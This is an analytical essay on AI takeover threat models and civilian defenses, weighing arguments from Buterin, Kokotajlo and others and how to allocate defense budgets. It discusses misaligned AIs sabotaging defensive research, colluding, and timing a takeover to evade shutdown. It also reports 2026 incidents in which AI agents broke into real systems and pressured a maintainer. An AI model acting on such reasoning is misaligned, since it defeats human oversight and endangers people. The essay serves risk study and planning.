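The takeover in *AI 2027* requires less persuasion than an assistant that detects lies and manipulation is designed to resist. Agent-5 wins trust by giving excellent advice, trading favors and lobbying, and *AI 2027* says the plot would still make sense if it were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. The assistant might find little to flag in advice that is mostly true and useful. Kokotajlo's more basic objection was that nobody in his story ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

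In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski objected to going through the cases one by one, because a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people can think of. His objection is a good reason not to treat three rebuttals as proof of safety. But it applies equally to every defense, so it can't help a planner choose among them. And even an unforeseen plan would be subject to the physical limits that RAND's proposed safeguards rely on.

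### Stopping an attack without winning the war

Buterin argued that these defenses would protect more than a few hobbyists only under three conditions. First, local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control them all. He thought this might or might not hold, depending on whether governments all come to rely on one contractor or choose a mixture of local and open-source systems. Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every country's defenses at once. Third, it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. His arguments about software and persuasion support the last two conditions.

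Kokotajlo agreed that meeting these conditions could prevent a sudden, total victory, but he denied that it would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, pointed out that Buterin's first condition might cover this threat, since Consensus-1 might not control every military force even in the United States. Finnveden doubted that local police forces could stand up to the national military, but he thought the government might buy military AI from several companies, which would divide control within the armed forces.

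Buterin, like Gruetzemacher, relied on deterrence. He argued that defenders don't need to win outright, because the prospect of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking. But such an AI may already have taken control, in which case deterrence would keep people alive but dependent on the AI.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but it holds back because people could still shut it down. Over the next two years, it makes itself indispensable and people hand it the army and the economy, until nobody could resist it. Deterring an AI helps much more if people use the delay to build defenses or find out what it wants.

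### Who would build the defenses

Buterin expected the technologies that threaten people to also protect them. Demski replied that in the story all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so the defensive technology would come from the attackers. They could fail to invent something that would block the takeover, or supply a poor version of it. Another commenter suggested that an AI might make air filters that stop every virus except the one it plans to release.

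Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought such omissions might expose the AI. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising lines of defensive research and have human experts draw up a separate list. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence of sabotage. The company could also train the AI to stop holding back. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to so much trouble, and that it was unclear how much these measures would help.

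Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily hide what it was doing. He compared it to OpenAI, which could develop strong safeguards against its own leaders gaining too much power and lobby to make them compulsory for every company. Its failure to do so doesn't convince the public that it has bad intentions, because people disagree about what it should be doing. Similarly, an AI could loudly support many defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would work.

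Suppose five inventions would stop a takeover, and the AI leaves out all five. If the experts have an independent 40 percent chance of thinking of each one, they have a 92 percent chance of thinking of at least one. Davidson is right that the evidence would probably exist. But if the experts' list also includes 20 ideas that the AI left out for innocent reasons, the company will see about 22 omissions, only about two of them sabotage. Someone who already distrusts the AI might investigate every omission, but someone who trusts it will probably accept its explanations.

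Finnveden thought that pressure from a few nonprofits would not change OpenAI's behavior, but that heavy pressure from the government and most of civil society would. He thought OpenBrain's employees would have that stronger kind of influence over their AIs. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company wanted these defenses and distrusted its AI. He had imagined that only a few junior employees would be suspicious, while the company's leaders trusted the AI and worried about competitors, terrorists and China.

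Sabotage is much harder when the equipment is already in place. An AI that becomes dangerous in 2028 can't have tampered with the design of a filter that a school installed in 2026. It could persuade people to remove the filter, or choose an attack that isn't airborne, but those plans take effort and may attract attention.

### How much a six-month lead is worth

A friendly rival could build the defenses instead, but it would have to be close behind the leader to make a difference. Kokotajlo accepted that an aligned rival could foil any particular plan, including a biological one, if it prepared carefully. He still thought a six-month lead was probably too large, because the leader might think of a strategy the rival hadn't, or undermine its countermeasures. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the frontier during the fastest period of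 progress. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra alignment work to delay a company by more than three months.

Davidson replied that six months didn't seem like much, since physical infrastructure takes years to roll out and a takeover also takes time. He concluded that a world in which only one company solves alignment is safer than Kokotajlo thinks. He also saw this as a reason not to merge all AI development into a single project.

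Much of this disagreement goes away if ideas and factories are measured separately. The story's robot economy would double in about a year on its own, so by the earlier formula a six-month lead gives the leader only about 1.4 times as many factories. But in the story, a century also passes within Agent-5's collective in six months of 2028. A rival six months behind would have nearly as many machines but lack that century of thought. It might handle a large, familiar job such as fitting ventilation well but fail to anticipate a new kind of weapon. Davidson's optimism therefore suits attacks that people already understand, but Kokotajlo's pessimism is a better fit for those nobody has imagined.

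Buterin himself had described the danger of a lead in an earlier interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. If every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if progress is faster than exponential, a small lead grows. The worst case is a single breakthrough that lets whoever finds it make all the other breakthroughs first. Because the value of a lead depends so heavily on the pace of progress, even an accurate measurement of today's gaps between developers wouldn't settle the argument.

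Whether civilian defenses would fail also depends partly on whether the runner-up stays independent. Kokotajlo imagined that in 2028 the leading companies would buy, join or crush their competitors. Buterin thought this was a reason to spread AI widely and to avoid helping one company or country get far ahead, since defense is unrealistic mainly in worlds where one actor has a large lead.

### Whether misaligned AIs would cooperate

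Like Christiano, Finnveden expected that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

A commenter called GideonF wasn't so sure. If there were three such AIs, one might prefer to help humans defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources, rather than settle for a third. If it simply wants the largest expected share, it should accept even if the alliance is slightly less than half as likely as the takeover to succeed and pay out. But if humans offer only 10 percent, the alliance would have to be more than three times as likely to succeed as the takeover, which is impossible if the takeover has a better than 30 percent chance.

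Finnveden agreed that cooperation among the AIs wasn't certain, but he doubted that humans would credibly offer so much. Davidson answered that they might not have to, because some AIs may get most of what they want from a small share of resources. He added that a few people with enough authority could make the offer. Humans also have courts and are used to honoring contracts. AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust one another's promises, and a single informer could expose the plot. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after they win.

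Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought any such bargain would be fake, because people couldn't enforce it or check that the AI was keeping it. He thought the AI would sabotage any checking tools they asked it for. Finnveden favored offering deals but didn't expect them to prevent takeover reliably. He put the chance that humans would make the necessary offer below 50 percent, even if it would save them. He also expected the AIs to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they would need to trust each other less. In *AI 2027*, the AIs do this by jointly designing Consensus-1 and gradually replacing themselves with it, so that neither side can easily cheat.

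Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making useful deals, while humans might not. But he thought an informer might provide evidence that people could understand, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of the company's computers. Finnveden worried that once AIs passed some level of ability, people could no longer judge which AIs were accusing the others truthfully.

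Having many AIs helps less than it seems to. If each of ten AIs had an independent 20 percent chance of informing on the rest, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one did. But Demski pointed out that even hundreds or thousands of companies would be training their AIs with similar methods on similar data. If the AIs all reason alike, ten of them may be hardly more likely to produce an informer than one. Adding human approvers also helps little if they would all believe the same forged order. A planner who wants AIs to watch one another should therefore care more about how differently they were trained than about how many there are.

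### When a friendly AI isn't enough

Some researchers doubt that aligned AIs could protect people even if they existed. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2022) argued that they would fail in many scenarios, because attack may be easier than defense, the aligned AIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He considered better cybersecurity, global coordination and social resilience unlikely to solve these problems. The feasible options might all be extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AIs that don't accept human correction, or building a massive defense system after a first catastrophe. He thought people were unlikely to carry out any of them.

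In Kokotajlo's story, people give a hostile AI whatever it asks for, whereas Byrnes worried that they would refuse a friendly one. Both mistakes are likely if nobody can tell a friendly AI from a hostile one, so a reliable way to check an AI's loyalties could do as much for civilian defense as a better vaccine. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, replied to Kokotajlo that he thought it mattered more whether humans in 2028 could evaluate alignment than whether they could build an aligned human-level AI.

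*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI is also handicapped by having to obey the law, while an attacker can hack servers, steal money and hire people under false pretenses. An AI working for the police could act only within their territory and only after someone broke the law. It could do nothing about a takeover by legal means such as lobbying, which is roughly how Agent-5 gains power. But defenders may have lawful access to money, staff and government cooperation. Seth Herd, commenting on the article, expected such defenses to work against AGI but not against an AI that could strategize and invent at a truly superhuman level. He called them a stopgap that would provide months to years of improved safety, but thought they might be crucial.

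Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that anyone would build the defenses in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of the psychosis that chatbots had apparently induced in some users, either before the cases appeared or after. He noted that even after Covid-19, governments hadn't shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defenses against the next threat.

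Yudkowsky's examples count against Buterin's inference that people will install the defenses technology will make possible. A society that can afford clean air in every building may still not pay for it. But the examples concern what people do by default, which a defensive planner is trying to change.

### What Kokotajlo conceded

Kokotajlo acknowledged that real events would probably be messier than his story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. He said that he and his co-writers had kept the plot simple partly to save words. He agreed that a later arrival would leave more room for defensive technology. He also shared Buterin's worry about people who think the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and hope it is aligned.

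He disagreed with Buterin's preference for making people harder to hurt rather than hunting down whoever might hurt them. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, he said, because they can't give everyone body armor. He thought the best strategy for superintelligence was to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time were aligned, and he wanted international coordination to govern their development.

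He challenged Buterin to write a competing story of about five pages, showing what people would build, where events would diverge from *AI 2027*, and how the misaligned AIs would fail. He predicted that writing it would expose timing problems. For example, the loyal assistants that protect officials from persuasion might not be technically possible until 2028, and by then the leading AI could already be working against whoever was building them. The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, has published a scenario based on defensive acceleration that runs to 2035, with input from Buterin. It offers the scenario as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction.

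Kokotajlo's team proposed a different approach when it described the future it would like to see. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team's plan depends on the United States and China agreeing to move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both countries can inspect. AIs from different companies and countries would monitor one another there, and development would pause for about ten years at the level of the best human experts. The team doesn't expect these controls to contain a superintelligence, so it would try to keep anyone from building one until people knew how to align it.

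### When the premise is true

Premise 5 is close to true in the *AI 2027* scenario. Every AI near the frontier is misaligned but trusted by the people in charge, and has two years to prepare an attack while controlling the factories that would make the defenses. Better filters might save some lives, but they wouldn't restore human control. The premise would also be true of an attack by a route that no existing defense covers, even if the other AIs were honest.

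The claim that civilian defenses would fail against a fast takeover is false, or at least much too strong, when an aligned AI is only a few months behind the attacking AI, people can recognize it as aligned, and the attacker needs time to build things in the physical world. The claim can also be false without any aligned AI, if people installed sturdy equipment before the dangerous system appeared and the attacker has to get past that equipment while humans still hold some power.

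These two ways of being wrong affect spending differently. In an earlier example, measure B beat the spare transformers if it had a one in five chance of adding 15 points to survival in a fast takeover. Suppose B is a program that depends on a friendly AI. If there is a 50 percent chance that a rival AI is close enough behind, a 40 percent chance that such a rival is aligned, and a 60 percent chance that leaders then trust it with the job, the chance that all three conditions hold is 12 percent. B is then worth about 1.3 points, less than the 2.0 points from the transformers.

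Suppose instead that B is equipment installed in advance, and that it adds the same 15 points whenever the attack has to pass through it. B then beats the transformers if the attack has to pass through it in more than about 19 percent of fast takeovers. The share of known attack routes that the equipment blocks is a poor estimate of how often that will happen, because an AI that can see the equipment will look for a way around it.

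## How likely a contestable takeover attempt is

For illustration, the running example assumes a 25 percent probability of a contestable takeover attempt. The real probability depends on how fast takeoff will be, how large leads are, and whether an AI would act before it was sure of winning. Evidence on these questions from 2025 and 2026 is mixed.

### How fast takeoff will be

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI systems may take over the work of improving AI. OpenAI published figures on this in November 2026, in *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents finished unaided rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25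 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over. OpenAI's researchers also said that people came up with most of the central ideas behind its latest models. One of them thought humans were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all confident that this would last.

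Finishing half of the short tasks doesn't double the pace of research, because the remaining work limits the overall speed. If agents did three quarters of the work ten times as fast and the rest took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 32.5 days, about a threefold speedup. Even if the agents did their share instantly, the project would still take 25 days. OpenAI said that hard-to-automate tasks and a shortage of computing power could slow progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

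METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data to look for the overall effect there, and reported on November 5, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

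That estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR wouldn't rule out a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. OpenAI's data suggest a much smaller change. According to iXBT, OpenAI measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is an increase of 17 percent, although the two periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ.

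Computing power gives less reason to expect a sudden jump. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter doubles about every nine months. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, the computing power sold per quarter would grow only about 1.6-fold during a six-month takeoff, so most of the gain in ability would have to come from better software. Epoch also estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. This capacity matters more for takeoff because the additional agents can work as researchers, but Epoch expects its growth to slow.

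The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* changed the dates only slightly and judged that events were moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*.

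METR's report then changed the group's mind. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also reported that Christiano thought a takeover might be possible within 6 to 12 months.

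The size of the revision is a reason for caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model put the chance of the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report at less than 4 percent. A model that was so far off after three months could be wrong again, in either direction. In November, the group used several methods and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

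These forecasts mainly predict when powerful AI will arrive, but contestability depends on how long takeoff lasts. If AI matched human researchers in 2027 but needed five more years to leave them far behind, defenders would still have time. The November forecast implies a short takeoff, since it gives a substantial chance that both milestones fall in the same year. Forecasters used to expect a slower takeoff. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of AI research to all of it in under a year, and about a 30 percent chance that it would take under three years. A newer toy model of his, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, predicts superintelligence in around a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

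There are also reasons to doubt the very fastest takeoffs. In August, the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time developers need to retrain a model before they can benefit from a new algorithm, which made such takeoffs less likely. Halstead set a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations to allow for unforeseen delays. But he put upper limits on many of the others, because AI could also speed up the design and production of chips.

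Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and his colleague Buck Shlegeris argued in a 2025 online debate with people from MIRI that even a year or two with near-human AI could help a great deal. Greenblatt disputed the claim that AI far surpasses people at a task almost as soon as it can do it. Shlegeris estimated that takeover would be about a third as likely if people first had three years with roughly human-level AI. The danger would be more obvious by then, and people could study the AIs for signs of misalignment and use them for research and security. Greenblatt guessed that if such AIs were well aligned, and a company gave a fifth of their labor to alignment, two months would produce as much work as 10,000 top experts could in about eight years.

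Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the hardest step, which is that methods tested only on AIs too weak to take over would still have to work the first time on AIs strong enough to do so. Another participant from MIRI thought that people who plan to use the window are too confident about what it will look like. These objections count more against relying on alignment research than against civilian defense, because near-human AIs could help a utility find flaws in its software even if nobody learned how to align their successors.

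A slower takeoff makes a takeover attempt more likely to be contestable, but it may also make an attempt less likely to happen. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a slow takeoff, and an AI would attempt a takeover in 90 percent of fast takeoffs and 30 percent of slow ones. Only 12.5 percent of attempts would then come in slow takeoffs (0.09 out of 0.72). A planner who assumed that 30 percent of attempts would come in slow takeoffs would overestimate how many are contestable.

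The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests a faster takeoff than most of these forecasters expected, and therefore fewer contestable attempts. The biggest caveat is that Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

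### How large leads are

Rankings of the top American developers' models change quickly, which suggests that public leads last only weeks or a few months. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, 2026, when only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later, it ranked a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

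Chinese developers are further behind. They also make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led open-weight models on an Artificial Analysis index. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the gap between Chinese and leading American models at about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index as of August. The forecasters suspected the true gap was larger, because with a four-month lag China should already have had a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and they didn't think it did.

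The index has recently grown by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points. If progress doubled in speed and the follower stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to about 10 points. As explained earlier, whether a lead is decisive depends on the pace of progress as well as the lead's length in months.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one internal model in July and two more by October, and had released none of them when METR reported. In *AI R&amp;D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz pointed out that, apart from a jump with Mythos, the recent acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. A developer could therefore be several months further ahead than the rankings suggest, although its rivals have unreleased models too.

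A lead could grow quickly if only one developer's research sped up. In six months, a company working at 1.9 times the old pace makes 11.4 months' worth of old-pace progress, so its lead over a rival still working at the old pace grows by 5.4 months. But OpenAI and Google have so far kept up with Anthropic in the public rankings. Either their research has sped up too, or Anthropic's best models are too new for the public to see the difference.

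Secrets also leak, and Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the finished model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it withheld details from METR's report partly to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. Theft would shorten the lead, but it wouldn't necessarily help defenders, because a stolen copy of a misaligned AI would be just as misaligned as the original and might cooperate with it.

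The public evidence on AI companies' leads is therefore more encouraging for defenders than the evidence on takeoff. Several companies are close to the frontier, so an attacker probably wouldn't be the only highly capable AI in the world. But this evidence comes from a period when people still did much of the research, so we can't infer whether the companies would stay close together once AI did nearly all of it.

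### Whether weaker AIs would act early

Even in a fast takeoff, an attempt could be contestable if the AI made it too soon. The main reason to expect this is Toby Ord's argument that an AI whose developer will soon replace it can't wait until it is sure of winning, at least if its successor has different goals.

Suppose an AI has a 15 percent chance of taking over if it acts now, and would have a 90 percent chance if it waited until it was much stronger. If its chance of lasting that long with its goals intact is below about 17 percent (0.15 / 0.9), it does better to act now. A model that expects to be replaced next month could easily be below that threshold. According to Greenblatt, an AI might also hurry because safety researchers might find a way to detect it, or because people might get better at working together against it.

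The counterargument is that an AI capable of planning a takeover would also be capable of waiting. A failed attempt would expose it and probably lead people to shut it down, while good behavior would earn it more trust and access. It may not need to survive if its successors share its goals. If the AI in the example thought there was a 50 percent chance that they would, waiting would give it a 45 percent chance of success, three times its chance if it acted now. But passing on its goals could be difficult, because a misaligned AI that helps build its successor faces its own version of the alignment problem. Early attempts are therefore most likely to come from AIs that can't stay in use and can't trust their successors to share their goals.

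Some early attempts would be too weak to count as contestable, because people would defeat them even without preparing. Those attempts would still help defenders by serving as warnings.

The incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to direct evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four cases where Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It judged the behavior misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it in these four cases.

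The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. With internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In an October study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario to find out why. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't make it attack less often, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

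The replays make it harder to blame the whole incident on a misunderstanding, since the model attacked just as often when the testers told it that the target was real. But they cover only one scenario, without protections that would normally be on. The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. Their better behavior might reflect better values, or only the belief that they were being tested.

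On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release.

None of these incidents was a bid for power. In the cases that Anthropic and the institute studied, the models were carrying out tasks that people had given them, but in ways those people hadn't intended. An AI that breaks into a computer to finish a test isn't necessarily trying to control anything afterwards. The incidents do show that current models can cause harm outside a test, even when they can recognize it as harm. People sometimes notice what the models are doing, which is slightly encouraging for defenders, because a model this careless might also be noticed if it did seek power.

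The incidents provide much less evidence about patient schemers. An AI waiting for the right moment would behave well in tests, as would an AI with no interest in power, so the absence of any known takeover attempt is weak evidence against scheming. The record of 2026 makes early and clumsy misbehavior seem somewhat more likely than before, but leaves Ord's argument about takeover attempts largely untested.

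The warnings have already changed what developers do. OpenAI reported that the time its researchers logged on safety and alignment work rose 77 percent between January and September, rising much faster after an incident in July. If this increase continues, it could prevent some takeover attempts and make others easier to resist.

### Where measures A and B tie

A planner can choose between the two measures in the running example without a precise probability. Let *c* be the probability of a contestable attempt. If the probability of no attempt stays at 15 percent, measure A (the spare transformers) is worth 8*c* points and measure B is worth 0.85 points, so they tie when *c* is 10.6 percent, the figure given earlier.

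Attempts of both kinds make up 85 percent of cases, so the measures tie when one attempt in eight is contestable. This fraction doesn't depend on how likely an attempt is. Two planners who disagree about whether AI will ever attempt a takeover can therefore still agree on which measure to buy, as long as they agree on whether more than one attempt in eight would be contestable.

The table below estimates the overall share of takeover attempts that are contestable, combining the uncertainties about takeoff speed and early action. It assumes that half of the attempts in slow takeoffs are contestable. The columns show different guesses for fast takeoffs, where an attempt is contestable mainly if the AI acts early or a friendly rival is close behind.

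| Share of attempts that come in slow takeoffs | 5% contestable in fast takeoffs | 10% contestable in fast takeoffs | 20% contestable in fast takeoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.5% | 22% | 29% |
| 15% | 11.8% | 16% | 24.5% |
| 5% | 7.3% | 12% | 21.5% |

Measure A is better in six of the nine cases. The original example, with 25 percent contestable attempts and 60 percent fast takeovers, gives a share of about 29 percent and matches only the most hopeful case. The lower rows are probably more relevant to someone who accepts the November forecasts, and there, which measure is better depends on early action and close rivals. If 20 percent of attempts in fast takeoffs are contestable, A is better even if slow takeoffs are rare, but if only 5 percent are, A is better only if at least about 17 percent of attempts come in slow takeoffs.

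Early arrival also lowers A's value because the transformers may not be ready in time. If there is only an even chance that they will be, A is worth 4*c* instead of 8*c*. If people can install B immediately, the point at which A and B tie then rises to about 21 percent of all cases, or one attempt in four, and A is better in only one of the nine cases.

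## Which measures each view would fund

The spare transformers and measure B are both civilian defenses. Funders who can also pay for prevention may fund the same measure even if they disagree about how to choose.

### Three measures in the running example

The table below compares three measures, assuming each receives equal funding. Pathogen detection means tests and sensors that catch an outbreak early. Emergency shutdown capacity means the switches, trained staff and legal powers needed to turn off data centers and networks quickly. The halt is work toward an international agreement to stop training the most advanced AI systems. As before, the numbers are illustrative, with a 60 percent probability of a fast takeover and a 25 percent probability of a contestable attempt.

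| Measure | Contestable attempt | Fast takeover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen detection | 4 points | 0 points | 1.0 points |
| Emergency shutdown capacity | 5 points | 0.5 points | 1.55 points |
| Halt on frontier training | 2 points | 3 points | 2.3 points |

A planner who weights cases by how much difference a defense can make ranks the halt first. One who looks only at the most likely case, the fast takeover, also ranks it first, because the halt adds 3 points there and the other measures add almost nothing.

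Now suppose that the halt adds only 1 point in a fast takeover. Its overall value falls to 1.1 points, so weighting by difference made favors shutdown capacity. The planner who looks only at the likeliest case still chooses the halt, because 1 point is more than 0.5. The two rules disagree whenever the halt adds between 0.5 and 1.75 points in a fast takeover. (The spare transformers, at 2.0 points, would beat both defenses in the table, and would beat the halt too unless it added more than 2.5 points in a fast takeover.)

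The 3-point figure is small because any one grant probably won't bring about a halt. A halt that took effect and lasted would add far more. In the running example, humanity loses 71.3 percent of the time, so each percentage point added to the chance of a lasting halt raises the chance of survival by about 0.71 points. Work on a halt therefore beats shutdown capacity if it makes a lasting halt at least 2.2 percentage points more likely, and a defender of MIRI's strategy would have to justify that estimate.

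The halt also has to last. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes policy plans that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. One of them, Plan S, would shut down frontier development indefinitely. The group is sympathetic to it, but thinks that even a well-run shutdown could collapse into another race within about a decade. If a halt had only an even chance of lasting long enough to prevent a takeover, the work would have to raise the probability of a halt by about 4.3 percentage points.

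Planners who want to turn hopeless scenarios into contestable ones would question the estimate that shutdown capacity adds 0.5 points in a fast takeover. To argue that it is worth as much as the halt, they would need to show that it makes slightly more than 2 of the 60 percentage points assigned to fast takeovers contestable, and that people survive about half of those takeover attempts.

Gruetzemacher's emergency shutdowns, Buterin's temporary cut in computing power, and Barnett and Scher's Off Switch all require a way to shut chips down. Each would depend on knowing where the chips are and being able to confirm that they are off. Spending on locating chips is therefore useful under every view, as long as no AI or would-be dictator can take over the controls. Supporters of the three plans would disagree later about who orders a shutdown and how long it lasts.

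### A defense budget and a safety budget

The formula doesn't favor civilian defense over prevention. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* used the phrase "playing to our outs" to argue for prevention. The commenter thought that humanity's best remaining chance was a sudden surge of political will to slow AI down, and that people should put most of their effort into having a plan ready for it. They considered the group's preferred plan inadequate because it did too little to stop researchers from publishing more efficient ways to train AI.

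In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports a similar objection from people who want a full pause. They say the plan turns a loss into a win in too few worlds. These critics weight worlds by how much difference the plan would make in them, and the measure they favor is further from civilian defense than almost anyone else's.

Whether planners are neglecting the fast takeover depends on which budget we look at. If they bought all three measures in the table and the benefits added up, they would gain 4.85 points, with 2.1 points (43 percent) coming from fast takeovers. If they could buy only the two civilian defenses, they would gain 2.55 points, with only 0.3 points (12 percent) coming from fast takeovers. The planners could have used the same rule for both budgets, but a critic who saw only the second would think they had almost given up on the most likely disaster.

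This answer works only if someone is paying for prevention. If every defense funder assumes that others are, and few are, the critics are right that total spending on prevention is too low. A defense funder should therefore check how much others spend on prevention before relying on it. If the total falls short, the next dollar may do more good in prevention than in defense.

Much of this money can't move between prevention and defense. A health ministry can buy virus tests but can't negotiate a treaty on computer chips, and an AI company's safety team can't order transformers for a power grid. Some of the most important prevention resources, such as computing power, aren't money. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that leading AI companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and urged cutting that to roughly 10 percent. That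 cut would take nothing from civilian defense budgets. The ranking in the table is most useful to foundations and legislatures, which can choose freely among all three measures.

A halt could also make civilian defenses more valuable. A few extra years would restore most of the value that slow projects, such as vaccine plants, lose if takeoff comes soon. Shutdown capacity also helps prepare for a halt, because a government that can already locate and switch off data centers has less left to build before it can enforce one. So a planner who compares the measures one at a time may underestimate the value of funding two of them together.

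### Greenblatt's five plans

In October 2025, Greenblatt made a real allocation of this kind for prevention. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each suited to a different amount of political will. He estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

In July 2026, five members of the *AI 2040* team, including Greenblatt, estimated how likely similar plans were to happen. The last column of the table gives their estimates.

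| Plan | Political conditions | Time for safety work | Odds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 3–15% |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | 8–15% |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | 10–20% |
| D | A small team inside the company has little support | Very little | 25–50% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None | Not given |

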